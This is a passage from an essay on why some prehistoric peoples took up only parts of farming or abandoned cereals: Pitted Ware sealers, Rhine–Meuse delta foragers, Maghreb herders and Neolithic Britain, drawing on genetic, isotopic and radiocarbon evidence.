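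The Pitted Ware people were therefore partial adopters of farming, and Vanhanen and colleagues reject the idea that they were becoming full farmers. They grew or used a little grain for a thousand years without coming to depend on it. This is what Bowles's figures would lead us to expect, since they suggest that a small plot is worth the work and a large one is not. Farming neighbours were not obviously pressing them to farm either, since on Gotland grindstones and domestic animals became part of Pitted Ware life mainly after the island's Funnel Beaker farmers had gone.

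### Parallel worlds in Estonia and Latvia

Farming reached the opposite shore of the Baltic more than a thousand years later. The Corded Ware people, who shared the steppe ancestry of Denmark's second wave of farmers, brought cattle, sheep and goats to Estonia and Latvia between about 2730 and 2490 BCE. Foragers there already made pottery and lived on fish and game.

Oras, Tõrv and colleagues (2023), in *Parallel worlds and mixed economies*, looked for signs that the foragers took up any of this. They analysed animal bones, plant remains, isotopes from 49 people and fats from 199 pottery samples. Seven Corded Ware pots had clearly held dairy food, but none of the foragers' pots had. The foragers' bones show diets ranging from mostly fish to a mix of fish and game, with no sign of farm produce. The two ways of life continued side by side for nearly a thousand years.

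The main practice these foragers did without was herding. The researchers found no securely dated cereals in the region until after 2000 BCE, so even the newcomers may have grown few crops or none. The newcomers also hunted and fished, and at least one moved towards the foragers' diet. A man buried in Corded Ware fashion at Ardu, in Estonia, ate food from the land as a child but more fish or other aquatic food as an adult. Few forager skeletons have secure dates, so some converts to herding may have gone unnoticed. But livestock did not dominate the region's animal bones until about 1000 BCE, some 1,500 years after the first livestock arrived, so any converts did not start a general change.

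### Why foragers could hold the coast

The simplest part of the explanation is seals, which gave the Pitted Ware people a rich food supply that needed no fields and let them live on small rocky islands that were nearly useless to farmers. The two groups therefore mostly wanted different land. Around Mälaren the early farms were largely inland, while the Pitted Ware camps were on the shore. Competition puts little pressure on a society that refuses a technology if the adopters do not want its territory.

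Cold summers are a weaker explanation than they first appear. Warden and colleagues reconstructed summer temperatures in the Baltic from microbial fats in a sediment core, and estimated population changes around its western and central parts from 1,960 radiocarbon dates. Temperature and population were closely correlated (0.73). Population roughly tripled as summers warmed by about 2 °C after 4050 BCE, and declined from about 3550 BCE as the long-term trend turned cooler.

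Models suggest that a one-degree change in temperature moves the northern limit of cereals by 100 to 150 kilometres, so even slight cooling could have hurt farmers near it. But the sea stayed fairly warm until about 2450 BCE, and one of its two warmest peaks came around 2550 BCE, when the Pitted Ware people had already occupied the coast for centuries. The strongest cooling came long after the farmers had left Mälaren. Cooler summers may have helped push them out, but do not explain why farmers stayed away for so long.

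Disease may have reduced the farmers' numbers. Seersholm and colleagues found plague bacteria in 18 of their 108 people, or 17 percent, and identified three separate infections within about 120 years. In one branch of the largest family, plague appears in the last two generations before the burials stop. They think plague could have contributed to the population decline across northern Europe between about 3350 and 2950 BCE. However, some people survived to bury the dead, and the ages at death do not resemble those from a catastrophe. These early strains also lacked a gene that helps plague survive in fleas, so they probably did not cause the bubonic form. Later strains without that gene circulated for more than 2,000 years without visibly reducing Bronze Age populations.

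Newer evidence makes it more likely that early plague could kill. In *Lethal plague outbreaks in Lake Baikal hunter-gatherers 5,500 years ago*, Macleod, Seersholm and colleagues (2026) found plague bacteria in 18 of 46 people from four cemeteries in Siberia. The first outbreak struck within a single generation, and unusually many of the dead were children aged 8 to 11.

However, those victims were foragers, so plague did not depend on crowded farming villages. It also reached the Pitted Ware people. Fraser and colleagues identified it in a man from Ajvide and a farmer woman from Ansarve, and *Neolithic Yersinia pestis infections in humans and a dog* reports it in a dog from Ajvide. The man and the woman seem to have had different strains, and Fraser and colleagues leave open how much harm either strain did. The dates also fit poorly, because most of the Falbygden cases are later than 3300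 BCE, when the farmers were already leaving Mälaren. Plague may have kept the number of farmers low, but the evidence does not show that it spared foragers.

The small number of farmers, whatever its cause, probably mattered most. Farming's competitive advantage was that it fed more people on the same land, and that advantage disappeared when the farming population shrank. Gotland is a partial exception, because the genomes suggest that its farmers came from a larger breeding population than its foragers. But such estimates reflect many generations of ancestors, not the number of people living on the island. The people buried at Ansarve were also somewhat isolated genetically, and one boy's parents were probably first cousins.

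### What ended it

The Battle Axe culture, the Swedish branch of Corded Ware, brought new farmers around 2800 BCE and lived near the Pitted Ware culture for about 500 years. Some Pitted Ware graves contain Battle Axe objects, but Coutinho, Günther and colleagues, in *The Neolithic Pitted Ware culture foragers were culturally but not genetically influenced*, found no Battle Axe ancestry in the people buried there. The Pitted Ware people had therefore borrowed customs without taking in newcomers, by marriage or otherwise.

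Both cultures gave way around 2300 BCE to a new, more uniform culture that relied much more on crops. Johannsen and colleagues describe thousands of flint sickles, large houses with grain stores, and a wider range of crops, including spelt, which tolerates cold better. They estimate that the population of southern Scandinavia grew until about 2100 BCE. This revival came after the Baltic had cooled, so better farming and a larger population must have mattered more than the climate.

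Nobody knows what happened to the last Pitted Ware people. The latest dated burial in the Gotland study is from between 2550 and 2300 BCE. The next genome from the island belongs to a man who died between 2030 and 1890 BCE and was buried in the old farmers' tomb at Ansarve. He had steppe ancestry and had grown up elsewhere, but one genome is not enough to tell whether the islanders had joined the newcomers or lost their land to them.

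In the far north of the Baltic, where farming arrived much later, some people may have lived mainly on seals into the late Middle Ages. Lahtinen, Hakamäki and Kuusela (2022), in *The most recent baltic sea marine hunter-gatherers*, analysed the teeth of a person buried at Suutarinniemi, in northern Finland, probably in the fifteenth century CE. The person had eaten large amounts of seal from early childhood to about the age of twenty and had probably grown up locally. One person may not represent a community, but excavators have found no farming tools at the settlement nearby. People buried in another cemetery a few hundred metres away, first used in the late fifteenth century, had eaten mostly fish, along with some farm produce.

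## The Rhine–Meuse delta and the eastern Maghreb: taking part of farming

The Pitted Ware people added a little barley to a life of sealing, but foragers in two other regions adopted much more of farming. In the delta of the Rhine and Meuse, in today's Netherlands and Belgium, people took up pigs, cattle and grain and kept fishing and hunting. In the eastern Maghreb, which covers Tunisia and north-eastern Algeria, people took up herding but not crops. Ancient DNA shows that local foragers left many descendants in both places. In Denmark, by contrast, newcomers largely replaced the foragers when farming began, so these two cases are better evidence of what people do with a new technology when they have time to choose.

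### Farming one piece at a time

The Linear Pottery farmers who stopped short of Denmark also settled the far south of the Netherlands around 5500 BCE. They kept to the loess, a fertile soil of wind-blown dust. North of it the rivers spread into peat swamps, lakes and tidal flats, where people lived on dry spots such as riverbanks and old sand dunes that rose above the marsh. *Persistent traditions* (Amkreutz 2013) lists the wild foods available to them, including red deer, wild boar, beaver, pike, ducks, geese, hazelnuts, water chestnuts and lily tubers.

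Archaeologists divide the delta's people into three successive cultures: Swifterbant (from about 5000 BCE), Hazendonk (4000 to 3500 BCE) and Vlaardingen (3500 to 2500 BCE). Amkreutz inventoried 159 sites in the region and sees one continuous tradition from the earlier foragers through all three cultures.

The delta's foragers knew of farming early. Farmers' stone tools reached their camps, and they began making pottery around 5000 BCE, probably after seeing the pottery of farmers to the south. *Reply to: No compelling evidence for early small-scale animal husbandry in Atlantic NW Europe* reports cereal grains at Bazel, in Belgium, by 4850 to 4600 BCE, which must have come from farmers on the loess. Bones of a few sheep or goats, dating from about 4450 to 4250 BCE, have been found at Hardinxveld, in the delta. The first known fields date from about 4240 BCE, some 1,250 years after farmers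 had settled on the loess.

Those fields lie on riverbanks near the town of Swifterbant. In *Early animal management in northern Europe*, Brusgaard, Kooistra and colleagues (2024) put the tilled plots at roughly 1,600 square metres, less than a quarter of a football pitch. Even at a tonne per hectare, a plot that size would have produced about 160 kilograms of grain, too little to feed one adult for a year. Hofmann, Peeters and Meyer report charred emmer wheat and barley from most Swifterbant sites, so grain was still a regular food.

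The people at Swifterbant also kept animals. Nearly all their cattle were too small to be aurochs, and sheep are not native to the region. One bone came from an unborn calf, and pig droppings contained cereal and sheep's wool, so there were live animals at the site and the inhabitants were not just trading for meat. They also caught plenty of fish and hunted otter, beaver and red deer. The banks sometimes flooded, so people probably lived there for only part of each year.

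Some of the cattle had come from elsewhere. Isotopes in their bones distinguish a group that grazed on open floodplain from one that fed in forest. Brusgaard, Kootker and Raemaekers (2026), in *Isotope analysis reveals mobility of the earliest cattle herds in northern Europe*, measured strontium in the cattle's teeth, which varies with the local geology. Four of the five forest-fed cattle they tested had grown up outside the region. One seems to have moved twice before it was a year old, unless its owners fed it fodder from different places. Cattle have to be driven, so people were moving with them.

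Archaeologists disagree about how long the whole change to farming took. Dreshaj, Dee and colleagues (2023) set out three views in *High-resolution Bayesian chronology of the earliest evidence of domesticated animals*. Most researchers favour a long, gradual transition that began with contact around 5300 BCE. Others think livestock and cereals arrived only around 4000 BCE, as in Britain and Scandinavia, but the Swifterbant fields are hard to reconcile with that date. A third group thinks farmers settled the coast early and used the inland sites as hunting and fishing stations, which would mean that the delta's supposed foragers were farmers. Nobody can check this because erosion has destroyed the coast of that period.

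### How much of the food came from farming

By about 3600 BCE some people in the delta depended on farming much more heavily. *Specialized cattle farming in the Neolithic Rhine-Meuse Delta* (Kamjan, Gillis and colleagues, 2020) examines Schipluiden, a Hazendonk settlement on a coastal dune where people lived year-round between 3630 and 3380 BCE. Cattle make up 42 percent of the hand-collected mammal remains, and the ages at which they died suggest that people kept them for both milk and meat. Seven teeth show that calves were born over about five and a half months of the year, which would have spread out the milk supply. The inhabitants also grew emmer and barley, hunted deer and wild boar, and caught eel, flounder and sturgeon.

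Earlier researchers concluded that these people ate a great deal of seafood, because their bones were rich in heavy nitrogen. Kamjan and colleagues found that the cattle's bones were rich in it too, probably because the animals grazed on salt marsh. Beef and milk could therefore account for much of the heavy nitrogen in the human bones, and they call the diet fully "Neolithic". Their correction is sound, but the label may go too far, because the people's nitrogen values were on average 5.2 parts per thousand above those of the cattle, while one step up the food chain adds about 3.5 by the study's own figure. Fish probably supplied some of the difference. The human sample is also only seven adults and a child.

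At Schipluiden, farming was more than a sideline to foraging. But one site cannot represent the whole delta. Amkreutz shows that wild animals remained important at many wetland sites until well into the third millennium BCE, and argues that the share of farmed food can be judged only for individual sites, not for a whole culture. In the availability model's terms, the delta's substitution phase lasted well over a thousand years.

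Amkreutz also makes the bolder claim that the delta people's outlook remained "essentially 'Mesolithic' for millennia", meaning that they went on thinking like foragers. The archaeological evidence is their flexible way of living, which continued as each new element arrived. That is evidence of what they did, but people who thought of themselves as farmers might have lived the same way if they faced the same floods.

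### Forager fathers and farmer mothers

In *Lasting Lower Rhine-Meuse forager ancestry shaped Bell Beaker expansion*, Olalde, Altena and colleagues (2026) assembled DNA from 112 people who lived in the delta and along the surrounding rivers and coasts between 8500 and 1700 BCE. In most of central and western Europe, the arrival of farming cut forager ancestry to below 30 percent. In the delta region it settled at about 40 to 50 percent and stayed there until around 2500 BCE, some 3,000 years later than in most of the continent. Leiden University's *DNA study reveals remarkable stability in prehistoric Low Countries populations* describes forager DNA as "predominant" until about 3000 BCE, which slightly overstates its share, since farmer ancestry made up 50 to 60 percent.

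The mixing was still under way when people first farmed the delta. Ten people from the Swifterbant culture varied greatly in their share of forager ancestry. A mother and daughter buried at Nieuwegein had only forager ancestors, another person had 84 percent forager ancestry, three had 60 to 63 percent and four had 37 to 45 percent. This counts against the idea that the inland sites were outposts of coastal farmers, since a colony of farmers is unlikely to have included people with no farmer ancestry.

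Farmer ancestry shows up more strongly on the X chromosome than on the non-sex chromosomes, which suggests that it came mainly through women, because women have two X chromosomes and men have one. Fathers pass the Y chromosome to their sons, and all 43 men whom the team could compare from before the Corded Ware period had Y lineages common among earlier foragers. Mothers pass on mitochondrial DNA, and 50 of 71 people had a type that came from farmers. The simplest explanation is that women from farming families joined forager communities and had children with local men.

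Olalde and colleagues suggest that these women probably brought knowledge of farming with them, and Quentin Bourgeois, one of the archaeologists on the team, puts it more firmly in Leiden University's account. The timing fits, since the earliest person in the sample with farmer ancestry, a woman at Nieuwegein, lived between about 4342 and 4171 BCE, just as the first fields appear. A woman who had grown up on a farm would have known how to sow barley and look after a cow. DNA can show who had children together, but not who taught whom to farm, or whether the women came as brides, refugees or captives. The absence of farmer Y lineages does suggest that farming families did not move into the delta as whole households.

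Farmers had absorbed some forager men on their way from Anatolia, so a "forager" Y chromosome could have arrived with a farmer. The team acknowledges that its method may undercount farmer lineages, although the X chromosome result does not depend on how Y chromosomes are classified. The sample is also uneven. Forty of the 112 people come from one grave community at Niedertiefenbach in western Germany, and 18 from caves in the Belgian Ardennes. The wetlands contribute only a handful of genomes from between about 3800 and 2500 BCE. Three of these, from Tiel, belonged to people who had only about 20 percent forager ancestry and probably came from a farming community to the south-east. The evidence for the pattern is therefore stronger across the wider region than in the wetlands.

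### The wetland argument

The usual explanation for the delta's slow and partial adoption of farming is the land. The marshes offered so many kinds of food in one place that people had little reason to hurry into farming, and few spots were dry enough for large fields or herds. A river could also change course, or the sea could turn fresh water brackish, and a camp used for generations might disappear within a year. People who moved between many food sources could absorb such losses better than people who depended on one field. Amkreutz describes the result as an "extended broad spectrum economy", in which crops and livestock were added to an already long list of foods.

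Harry Fokkens, an archaeologist on the DNA study, adds that the waterways kept distant communities in touch, so ideas could spread without whole populations moving. Based on Bowles's figures, one would also expect people with plentiful wild food to keep only a small garden.

Poor ground explains the reliance on wild food better in the fifth millennium BCE than in the two millennia that followed. Until about 4000 BCE the rising sea pushed the coast and its swamps inland, and the area around Swifterbant flooded and became uninhabitable. The rise then slowed and dry land expanded. Schipluiden stood on this new land, and a large herd thrived there. Later people farmed the same river valleys even more intensively. The communities that still relied heavily on wild food after about 4000 BCE may therefore simply have preferred it.

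It also helped the delta people that farmers did not want their land. Farmers in the south stayed on the loess for centuries. When Funnel Beaker farmers arrived in the north-east around 3500 BCE, they settled on sandy uplands where archaeologists have found no trace of earlier inhabitants. As on the Baltic coast, the two groups mostly lived on different ground, so the delta people could choose how much to farm without losing their territory.

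### The plough and the Bell Beaker people

Around 3000 BCE the ard, a simple plough that scratches a furrow without turning the soil, reached the delta. It let a household with draught animals work far more land than it could by hand. Farming in the late Vlaardingen culture became more intensive at about the same time, and people there also began using the pottery of the Corded Ware newcomers.

The delta people adopted the pots but not the burial mounds, and very few newcomers joined them. Olalde and colleagues report three genomes from these settlements. One woman had no steppe ancestry, and the other two people had 84 to 88 percent local ancestry. One of these two, a man who died between about 2852 and 2574 BCE, had a Corded Ware Y chromosome, so at least one male newcomer had married in some generations earlier. Three genomes are a small sample, but they suggest that descendants of the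 old population took up heavier farming themselves. They were already giving up their long-standing mix of farming and foraging before anyone replaced them.

The population changed after about 2500 BCE, when people using Bell Beaker pots appeared in the delta. All 13 of their genomes have mostly Corded Ware ancestry, with only 13 to 18 percent from local people. This time both men and women had moved in. Several centuries may separate the last Vlaardingen genomes from the first Bell Beaker ones, so the change may have been gradual. The small local contribution is well supported, because statistical models that leave out the delta's distinctive mixture fit the data badly. People of this mixed ancestry then spread through north-western Europe, including Britain, where they replaced at least nine-tenths of the earlier farmers' ancestry.

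The delta people's limited farming is unlikely to explain why they were eventually replaced. Denmark's first farmers had depended on crops and cattle for a thousand years, yet people with steppe ancestry replaced them about as thoroughly. Olalde and colleagues do not claim to know what set off the migration. The newcomers to the delta settled in the same river valleys as the people before them and also combined farming with hunting. Either they came from a similar landscape or they learned from the locals how to live in this one.

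### Herds without fields in the Maghreb

The foragers of the eastern Maghreb belonged to the Capsian culture. They ate land snails, big game and wild plants, and camped in the open beside large heaps of shells, mostly from the snails. From about 6050 BCE they used obsidian, a volcanic glass, from Pantelleria, an island between Tunisia and Sicily, so somebody was crossing the sea.

Sheep and goats, probably from the Levant, had reached north-eastern Africa by about 6250 BCE and spread westwards. At Doukanet el Khoutifa in Tunisia, people kept sheep or goats and a smaller number of cattle, especially after about 5050 BCE. Lipson, Ringbauer and colleagues (2025) report in *High continuity of forager ancestry in the Neolithic period* that people who kept these animals still made Capsian kinds of stone tools and ornaments, ate snails, and followed the custom of pulling out healthy teeth. *Land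 Snails as a Diet Diversification Proxy during the Early Upper Palaeolithic* reports that excavators at Haua Fteah, a cave in Libya, also found snail shells from meals in both Capsian and Neolithic layers.

No crops have been found at Doukanet el Khoutifa. People grew them further east and further west in North Africa, but they reached the eastern Maghreb only much later. It is unclear whether people there could have grown them earlier. Lipson and colleagues suggest that the region may have suited crops less well than Europe or Morocco. Tunisia exported grain in Roman times, but that was thousands of years later, and the climate may have been different. Crops may also have been hard to combine with moving animals to pasture, though nobody has shown that this is why people did not grow them.

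### What nine genomes can show

Lipson and colleagues sequenced DNA from nine people. One was a much earlier forager from Algeria, and two lived at Djebba in Tunisia around 6000 BCE, before herding was established there. One of the two had about 6 percent ancestry from European foragers, who had presumably crossed from Sicily. Only six date from the period of herding, five from Doukanet el Khoutifa and one from Hergla on the Tunisian coast.

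The two people with the most local ancestry belong to the earlier phase at Doukanet el Khoutifa. About 92 percent of their ancestry was local when the team analysed them together, and the rest came from European farmers. One of them lived around 5050 BCE, and the other is undated. The other three people from the site lived a few centuries later. About three-quarters of their ancestry was local, and most of the rest was Levantine. The person from Hergla lived around 3950 BCE. The models fit this genome less well, but in the best-fitting ones a little over half its ancestry was local.

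Morocco looks very different at first. Around 5250 BCE, people at Kaf Taht el-Ghar had about 80 percent of their ancestry from European farmers. Simões and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Northwest African Neolithic initiated by migrants from Iberia and Levant* that migrants from Europe brought farming to Morocco and that local groups then quickly took it up.

The contrast between 92 and 80 percent is real, but each figure is the extreme for its region. At Ifri n'Amr o'Moussa, a site near Kaf Taht el-Ghar and about two centuries younger, people had at least 90 percent local ancestry. Neighbouring communities in Tunisia could have differed as much as these Moroccan ones did, but nearly all the Tunisian evidence for the herding period comes from a single site. The two people with the most local ancestry seem to have had parents about as closely related as second cousins, so they may have belonged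 to a small group that married among itself.

Each person has thousands of ancestors, so even two or three good genomes are enough to show that newcomers had not replaced the community at Doukanet el Khoutifa. But six genomes spread over more than a thousand years are too few to estimate the average ancestry of people in the eastern Maghreb or to rule out a farming village of European descent there.

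They also don't show that local people took up herding entirely by choice. Levantine ancestry appears at Doukanet el Khoutifa at about the time its people began to rely more on animals. Herders may have arrived with their flocks and married in, as farmers' daughters seem to have done in the delta. Lipson and colleagues suggest that the newcomers' share of ancestry may have stayed small because local foragers came through a cold spell around 6250 BCE in larger numbers than foragers in Europe, and because fewer farmers arrived. Their genetic estimates of population size tentatively support the first explanation.

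### Whether this was refusal

Neither people refused farming altogether. The delta people delayed it for more than a thousand years after farmers settled nearby, then practised only part of it for another thousand before the plough led them to farm more. The herders of the eastern Maghreb grew no crops, but this was a refusal only if their land could have supported them. The people of Schipluiden and the later herders at Doukanet el Khoutifa may have relied on domesticates enough to count as farmers of an unusual kind. Both cases are weaker evidence against universal adoption than Denmark is.

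These cases are better evidence against the idea that farming comes as a package. The delta people had pots centuries before they had fields, and fields more than six centuries before their first known year-round settlement. The people of the eastern Maghreb adopted livestock but not grain, while the Pitted Ware people used grain and kept few animals. These different orders of adoption do not fit Barnett and colleagues' idea of fixed developmental stages. A looser version, in which every order eventually leads to the same outcome, might still hold.

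Partial adoption also had a practical advantage. A household with fish, game, a few cows and a barley plot could survive the failure of any one of them. If its community stayed small, it could avoid the trap that Lenton and Scheffer describe, but nobody has measured the delta's population well enough to know whether this happened there. The compromise lasted longer than most states have, though the heavier farming after 3000 BCE suggests that it was not permanently stable.

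## Britain: farmers who largely stopped growing cereals

The Pitted Ware people and the people of the Rhine–Meuse delta were foragers who took up parts of farming, whereas farmers in Britain seem to have given up a part of it. Migrants from the Continent brought wheat, barley and livestock around 4000 BCE. From about 3300 BCE their descendants largely stopped growing cereals, but they kept cattle and pigs and gathered hazelnuts. They lived this way during the centuries when they built Stonehenge, whose first ditch dates from about 2950 BCE and whose largest stones went up around 2500 BCE.

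Archaeologists agree that these people could grow cereals, because their ancestors had done so on the same ground for about 700 years. They disagree about whether these people really stopped, and why.

### Dating the grain itself

The case rests mainly on *Did Neolithic farming fail?* (Stevens and Fuller 2012), which compiled more than 700 radiocarbon dates from the British Isles, each measured directly on a crop or an edible wild plant. Direct dating matters especially in Britain, where people have grown cereals widely for the last 3,500 years and later grains often turn up in older ground. About 19 percent of the dated crop remains were from around 500 BCE or later. Excavators worked carefully at Durrington Walls, a large settlement near Stonehenge, but none of the cereals they dated was Neolithic. *Excavations at West Amesbury Farm* (Pelling 2019) reports medieval and later crops in prehistoric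 features a few kilometres away.

A radiocarbon date is a range of likely years, sometimes a wide one. One measurement on emmer wheat from Woolwich in London gives a range of 3940 to 3370 BCE, and a more precise one from the same site gives 3770 to 3630 BCE. Stevens and Fuller spread each date's probability over its range, then added the probabilities for all the dates together. A high total for a century means that many dated remains come from it. They assume that more people leave more settlements and burnt food, so they also treat the total as a rough measure of population.

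Cereals appeared in Britain around 4000 BCE, and the population grew quickly. Wild foods made up a larger share from about 3650 BCE, and after 3350 BCE population, cereals and wild foods all declined. In *Alternative strategies to agriculture*, Stevens and Fuller (2015) estimate that the mainland population fell to about a quarter of its earlier level. The number of radiocarbon dates on cereals fell to 13 percent of its earlier level, then to a trace over the next three centuries. A little grain reappeared around 2450 BCE, but large-scale cereal farming returned only around 1500 BCE, in the Middle Bronze Age.

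Nuts came to make up more of what Britons ate, but there were far fewer people, and there is no sign that they gathered more nuts in total. The number of radiocarbon dates on wild foods fell to about 30 percent of its earlier level, although it more than doubled relative to the number on cereals. Popular accounts usually say that Britons went back to hazelnuts, which leaves out the fall in population.

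### The Scottish objection

Bishop (2015), in *Did Late Neolithic farming fail or flourish?*, tested the claim against evidence from Scotland and argued that the importance of cereals varied too much from place to place for one account to fit the whole of the British Isles. An earlier review of 75 Scottish sites by Bishop, Church and Rowley-Conwy, *Cereals, fruits and nuts in the Scottish Neolithic*, had already concluded that crops were the mainstay for some groups and that wild plants remained important.

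Stevens and Fuller had said from the start that barley growing continued on the Scottish islands until about 2850 BCE, so the dispute was mainly about the mainland. They went through thirteen mainland sites that Bishop had put forward and found that only four clearly had more than ten grains. Tinto Sands had two grains, and the charcoal dates from the site were Bronze Age and Saxon. Lairg had 3,546 grains, but the only date came from wood charcoal whose connection to the grain is unclear. Stoneyhill Farm was a good case, with more than 825 grains, mostly barley, and direct dates between about 3370 and 3100 BCE.

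Bishop's evidence therefore puts the end of mainland Scottish farming later, at about 3000 BCE, and includes almost nothing from the following centuries. Two dated barley grains from East Lothian hint that someone was still growing the crop between 3000 and 2500 BCE.

In a second reply, *Summed radiocarbon probability distributions from cereal grains* (2015), Bishop objected to the method itself, arguing that summed dates on grain do not measure how important cereal growing was. This is a good objection, because a single grain and a store of several thousand can each produce one date. Archaeologists also choose what to send to the laboratory, and if they prefer nutshell whenever a pit contains both, the totals will partly reflect that preference. In *The return of the Beaker Folk?* (2021), Armit and Reich accept the broad pattern but add that the totals take no account of irregularities in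 the curve that converts radiocarbon years to calendar years.

Stevens and Fuller answer that a bias towards dating one period would not produce a rise, a fall and another rise. They also think it implausible that archaeologists neglected the period of Stonehenge. The second argument is weaker than it looks, because archaeologists studying that period have often dug at monuments, where people seldom burned food.

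### Counting grains instead of dates

Work in Wales and around Stonehenge avoids some of these problems by counting excavated plant remains. *Neolithic Farming and Wild Plant Exploitation in Western Britain* (Treasure, Gröcke and colleagues, 2019) reviewed remains from 95 Welsh sites. Cereals were found at 57 percent of the Early Neolithic sites. In the later periods both the number of sites with cereals and the amount of grain fell, and no Middle Neolithic site had more than twenty cereal remains. The later sample includes more monuments, which exaggerates the drop, but cereals are also rarer when pits are compared only with pits. One later site, Capel Eithin on Anglesey, had 457 cereal remains, but nobody has dated them directly.

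*Understanding Middle Neolithic food and farming* (Worley, Madgwick and colleagues, 2019) examines five pits at West Amesbury Farm, near Stonehenge, that people filled between about 3300 and 2900 BCE. The team washed 1,445 litres of soil through fine mesh to catch charred seeds and found hazelnut shell but no Neolithic crops. The pits also held cattle and pig bones, and strontium and sulphur isotopes suggest the animals could have grown up locally. Residues in pots and in the tartar on human teeth show that people used milk. Other pits of the period in Wiltshire look much the same.

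Some sites elsewhere in England are exceptions. At Clifton Quarry in Worcestershire, excavators found several thousand barley grains, directly dated to the Late Neolithic (about 2900 to 2200 BCE). Barley and emmer from The Stumble in Essex have been dated to the same period. Worley and colleagues expect more such finds. A few thousand grains could be one household's harvest, but someone must have saved seed from year to year or brought it from people who did.

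The best-known objection is that hazelnut shells survive better than grain, because people threw shells on the fire as waste but burned grain only by accident. This bias makes it impossible to say what share of anyone's diet came from nuts. But it can't by itself explain the decline, because it applied just as much in 3800 BCE as in 3000 BCE. It could create a false decline only if people changed how they handled grain, perhaps by cleaning it away from their camps.

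Chemical evidence shows that charred seeds can miss a great deal of cereal use. *Neolithic culinary traditions revealed by cereal, milk and meat lipids in pottery* reports traces of wheat, often together with milk, in pots from crannogs (small artificial islands in Scottish lochs) dating to about 3600 to 3300 BCE. Charred wheat is virtually absent from that region. The pots are mostly older than the decline, so they do not contradict it, but the same test on pots from 3000 BCE would be better evidence than dating another hundred nutshells.

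Armit and Reich list other signs of little farming between 2900 and 2450 BCE. Woodland grew back, settlements are scarce, isotopes in human bone point to more animal protein, and teeth show little of the decay that starchy food causes. The teeth are poor evidence because, as Stevens and Fuller note, early farmers who certainly ate cereals also had few cavities. The isotopes are also weak evidence about cereals, since eating starch hardly affects them.

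This is strong evidence that cereal growing declined steeply on the mainland, especially in southern England and Wales, but not that it stopped everywhere. Farmers on the Scottish islands kept growing barley for centuries longer, and a few communities in England grew or obtained grain when most did not. Nobody returned fully to foraging either. People who herded cattle and pigs were still farmers, so Britain is at most a partial reversal.

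### Weather, soil and blight

Stevens and Fuller think the main cause was the climate. Temperatures seem to have dropped between about 3600 and 3350 BCE, and the next few centuries were wetter. Rain at harvest time cuts yields and spoils stored grain, and mainland Britain had few storage pits or granaries to carry people through a bad year. Sediment from Templevanny Lough in western Ireland shows an especially cool, wet spell from 3360 to 3290 BCE, when people left the area and the forest returned. In northern Britain wheat disappears first, and the dated cereals after 3400 BCE are all barley, as one would expect if bad weather was to blame, since barley tolerates cold better. But climate records often conflict, sometimes even at one site, and there are so many that it is easy to find a cold spell close to any decline.

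Stevens and Fuller doubt that farmers wore out the soil. Long-running field experiments show that continuous cropping does not necessarily exhaust the ground, and serious erosion mostly dates from the Bronze Age onwards. Armit and Reich give soil damage more weight, at least in some areas. Another suggested explanation is that the first crops arrived without their pests and diseases, which reached Britain later. Stevens and Fuller accept that this may have happened.

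The fall in population could be both a result and a cause of the decline in cereal growing. Failed harvests kill people or leave them with fewer surviving children, and a smaller population needs less grain. Britain's farmers may have escaped the population trap that Lenton and Scheffer describe because their numbers fell. With perhaps a quarter of the earlier population, each household had more woodland for its pigs and more hazel trees, and a field of emmer was no longer worth so much work. Some farmers may have had little to give up. Treasure and colleagues measured nitrogen isotopes in Early Neolithic grain from Wales, and 40 of 44 emmer samples showed little or no manuring, unlike the heavily manured grain from Lismore Fields in Derbyshire. The sample is small, but a lightly worked plot is easier to abandon than one a family has manured for generations.

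### Was it a decision?

The anthropologist David Graeber and the archaeologist David Wengrow made the episode famous in their 2021 book *The Dawn of Everything*. In an extract, *Unfreezing the ice age* (2021), they write that giving up agriculture could hardly have been "anything but a self-conscious decision". They reason that no new population replaced the farmers when cereals declined and no powerful foragers forced them to abandon their crops, so the people of England weighed up cereal farming and collectively decided to live another way. As a hint of how people could have coordinated this, they point to Stonehenge, with its stones from Wales, and to the cattle and pigs that people drove long distances to feasts at Durrington Walls.

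The argument by elimination leaves out the explanations that archaeologists favour, which are bad harvests and a shrinking population. The evidence for coordination, the feasts and the great stones, dates from around 2500 BCE, some 800 years after the decline began, so it cannot show how people made decisions in 3300 BCE. Armit and Reich suggest that the monuments may have been a response to crisis, built by small, scattered communities that needed one another. The decline also took several centuries and ran differently in Orkney, Essex and Wiltshire, which looks more like thousands of households each sowing a little less, or not sowing again after a bad year, than like one collective decision.

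Still, Graeber and Wengrow have a point, because climate alone does not explain the change. In response to the worsening climate, people on the colder Scottish islands grew more barley, while those on the mainland moved around more and ate a wider range of wild food. Stevens and Fuller themselves conclude that culture shaped the outcome as much as the weather. Warmer conditions returned around 3200 BCE, yet cereals stayed rare on the mainland for some 800 years. If bad weather had been the only obstacle, farmers should have started growing them again.

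Necessity reasonably explains why people stopped growing cereals, but not why they did not resume. By 3000 BCE most of them had probably never grown grain, and their families were used to living without it. Whether that counts as restraint depends on whether they still thought of cereals as something they could have. People who built monuments with others from all over Britain had a good chance of meeting somebody who grew barley, and growing it was not hard to learn. But nothing they left behind shows whether they considered growing it and decided against it.

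### The sea, and the end of it

Giving up cereals is dangerous when more numerous neighbours want the land, but Britain's herders had no such neighbours, so they could let fields return to woodland without losing them. Armit and Reich report that contact between Britain and the Continent seems to have stopped in this period, and the nearest committed grain growers, on the Scottish islands, were few and also declined after about 2850 BCE.

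The sea probably protected Britain only because few people on the far side needed to cross it. Farmers had crossed it with their animals around 4000 BCE and could have done so again at any time, but populations had fallen across much of temperate Europe. People in other parts of the north turned away from cereals even without sea around them.

That began to end around 2450 BCE, when Bell Beaker migrants arrived and, within a few centuries, replaced most of the gene pool. There is little sign of fighting. Armit and Reich think the local population was sparse enough for the newcomers to settle on underused land, which may have helped attract them. They also raise the possibility that the newcomers brought new diseases. Some of the older population may have survived for a while without showing up in the DNA, because Late Neolithic people seldom buried bodies whole. They probably treated most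 of their dead in ways that leave little trace, such as exposing them in the open, and most of the remains that excavators find are cremated.

If giving up cereals kept the population low, it would have made Britain easier to take over, and the refusal would have put its people at a competitive disadvantage long afterwards. This is hard to prove because bad harvests may have reduced the population first. The newcomers' success also did not depend on grain. Low levels of cereal growing reappeared when they arrived, but their descendants remained largely herders until about 1500 BCE, more than nine centuries later.

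## California: dense populations without food crops

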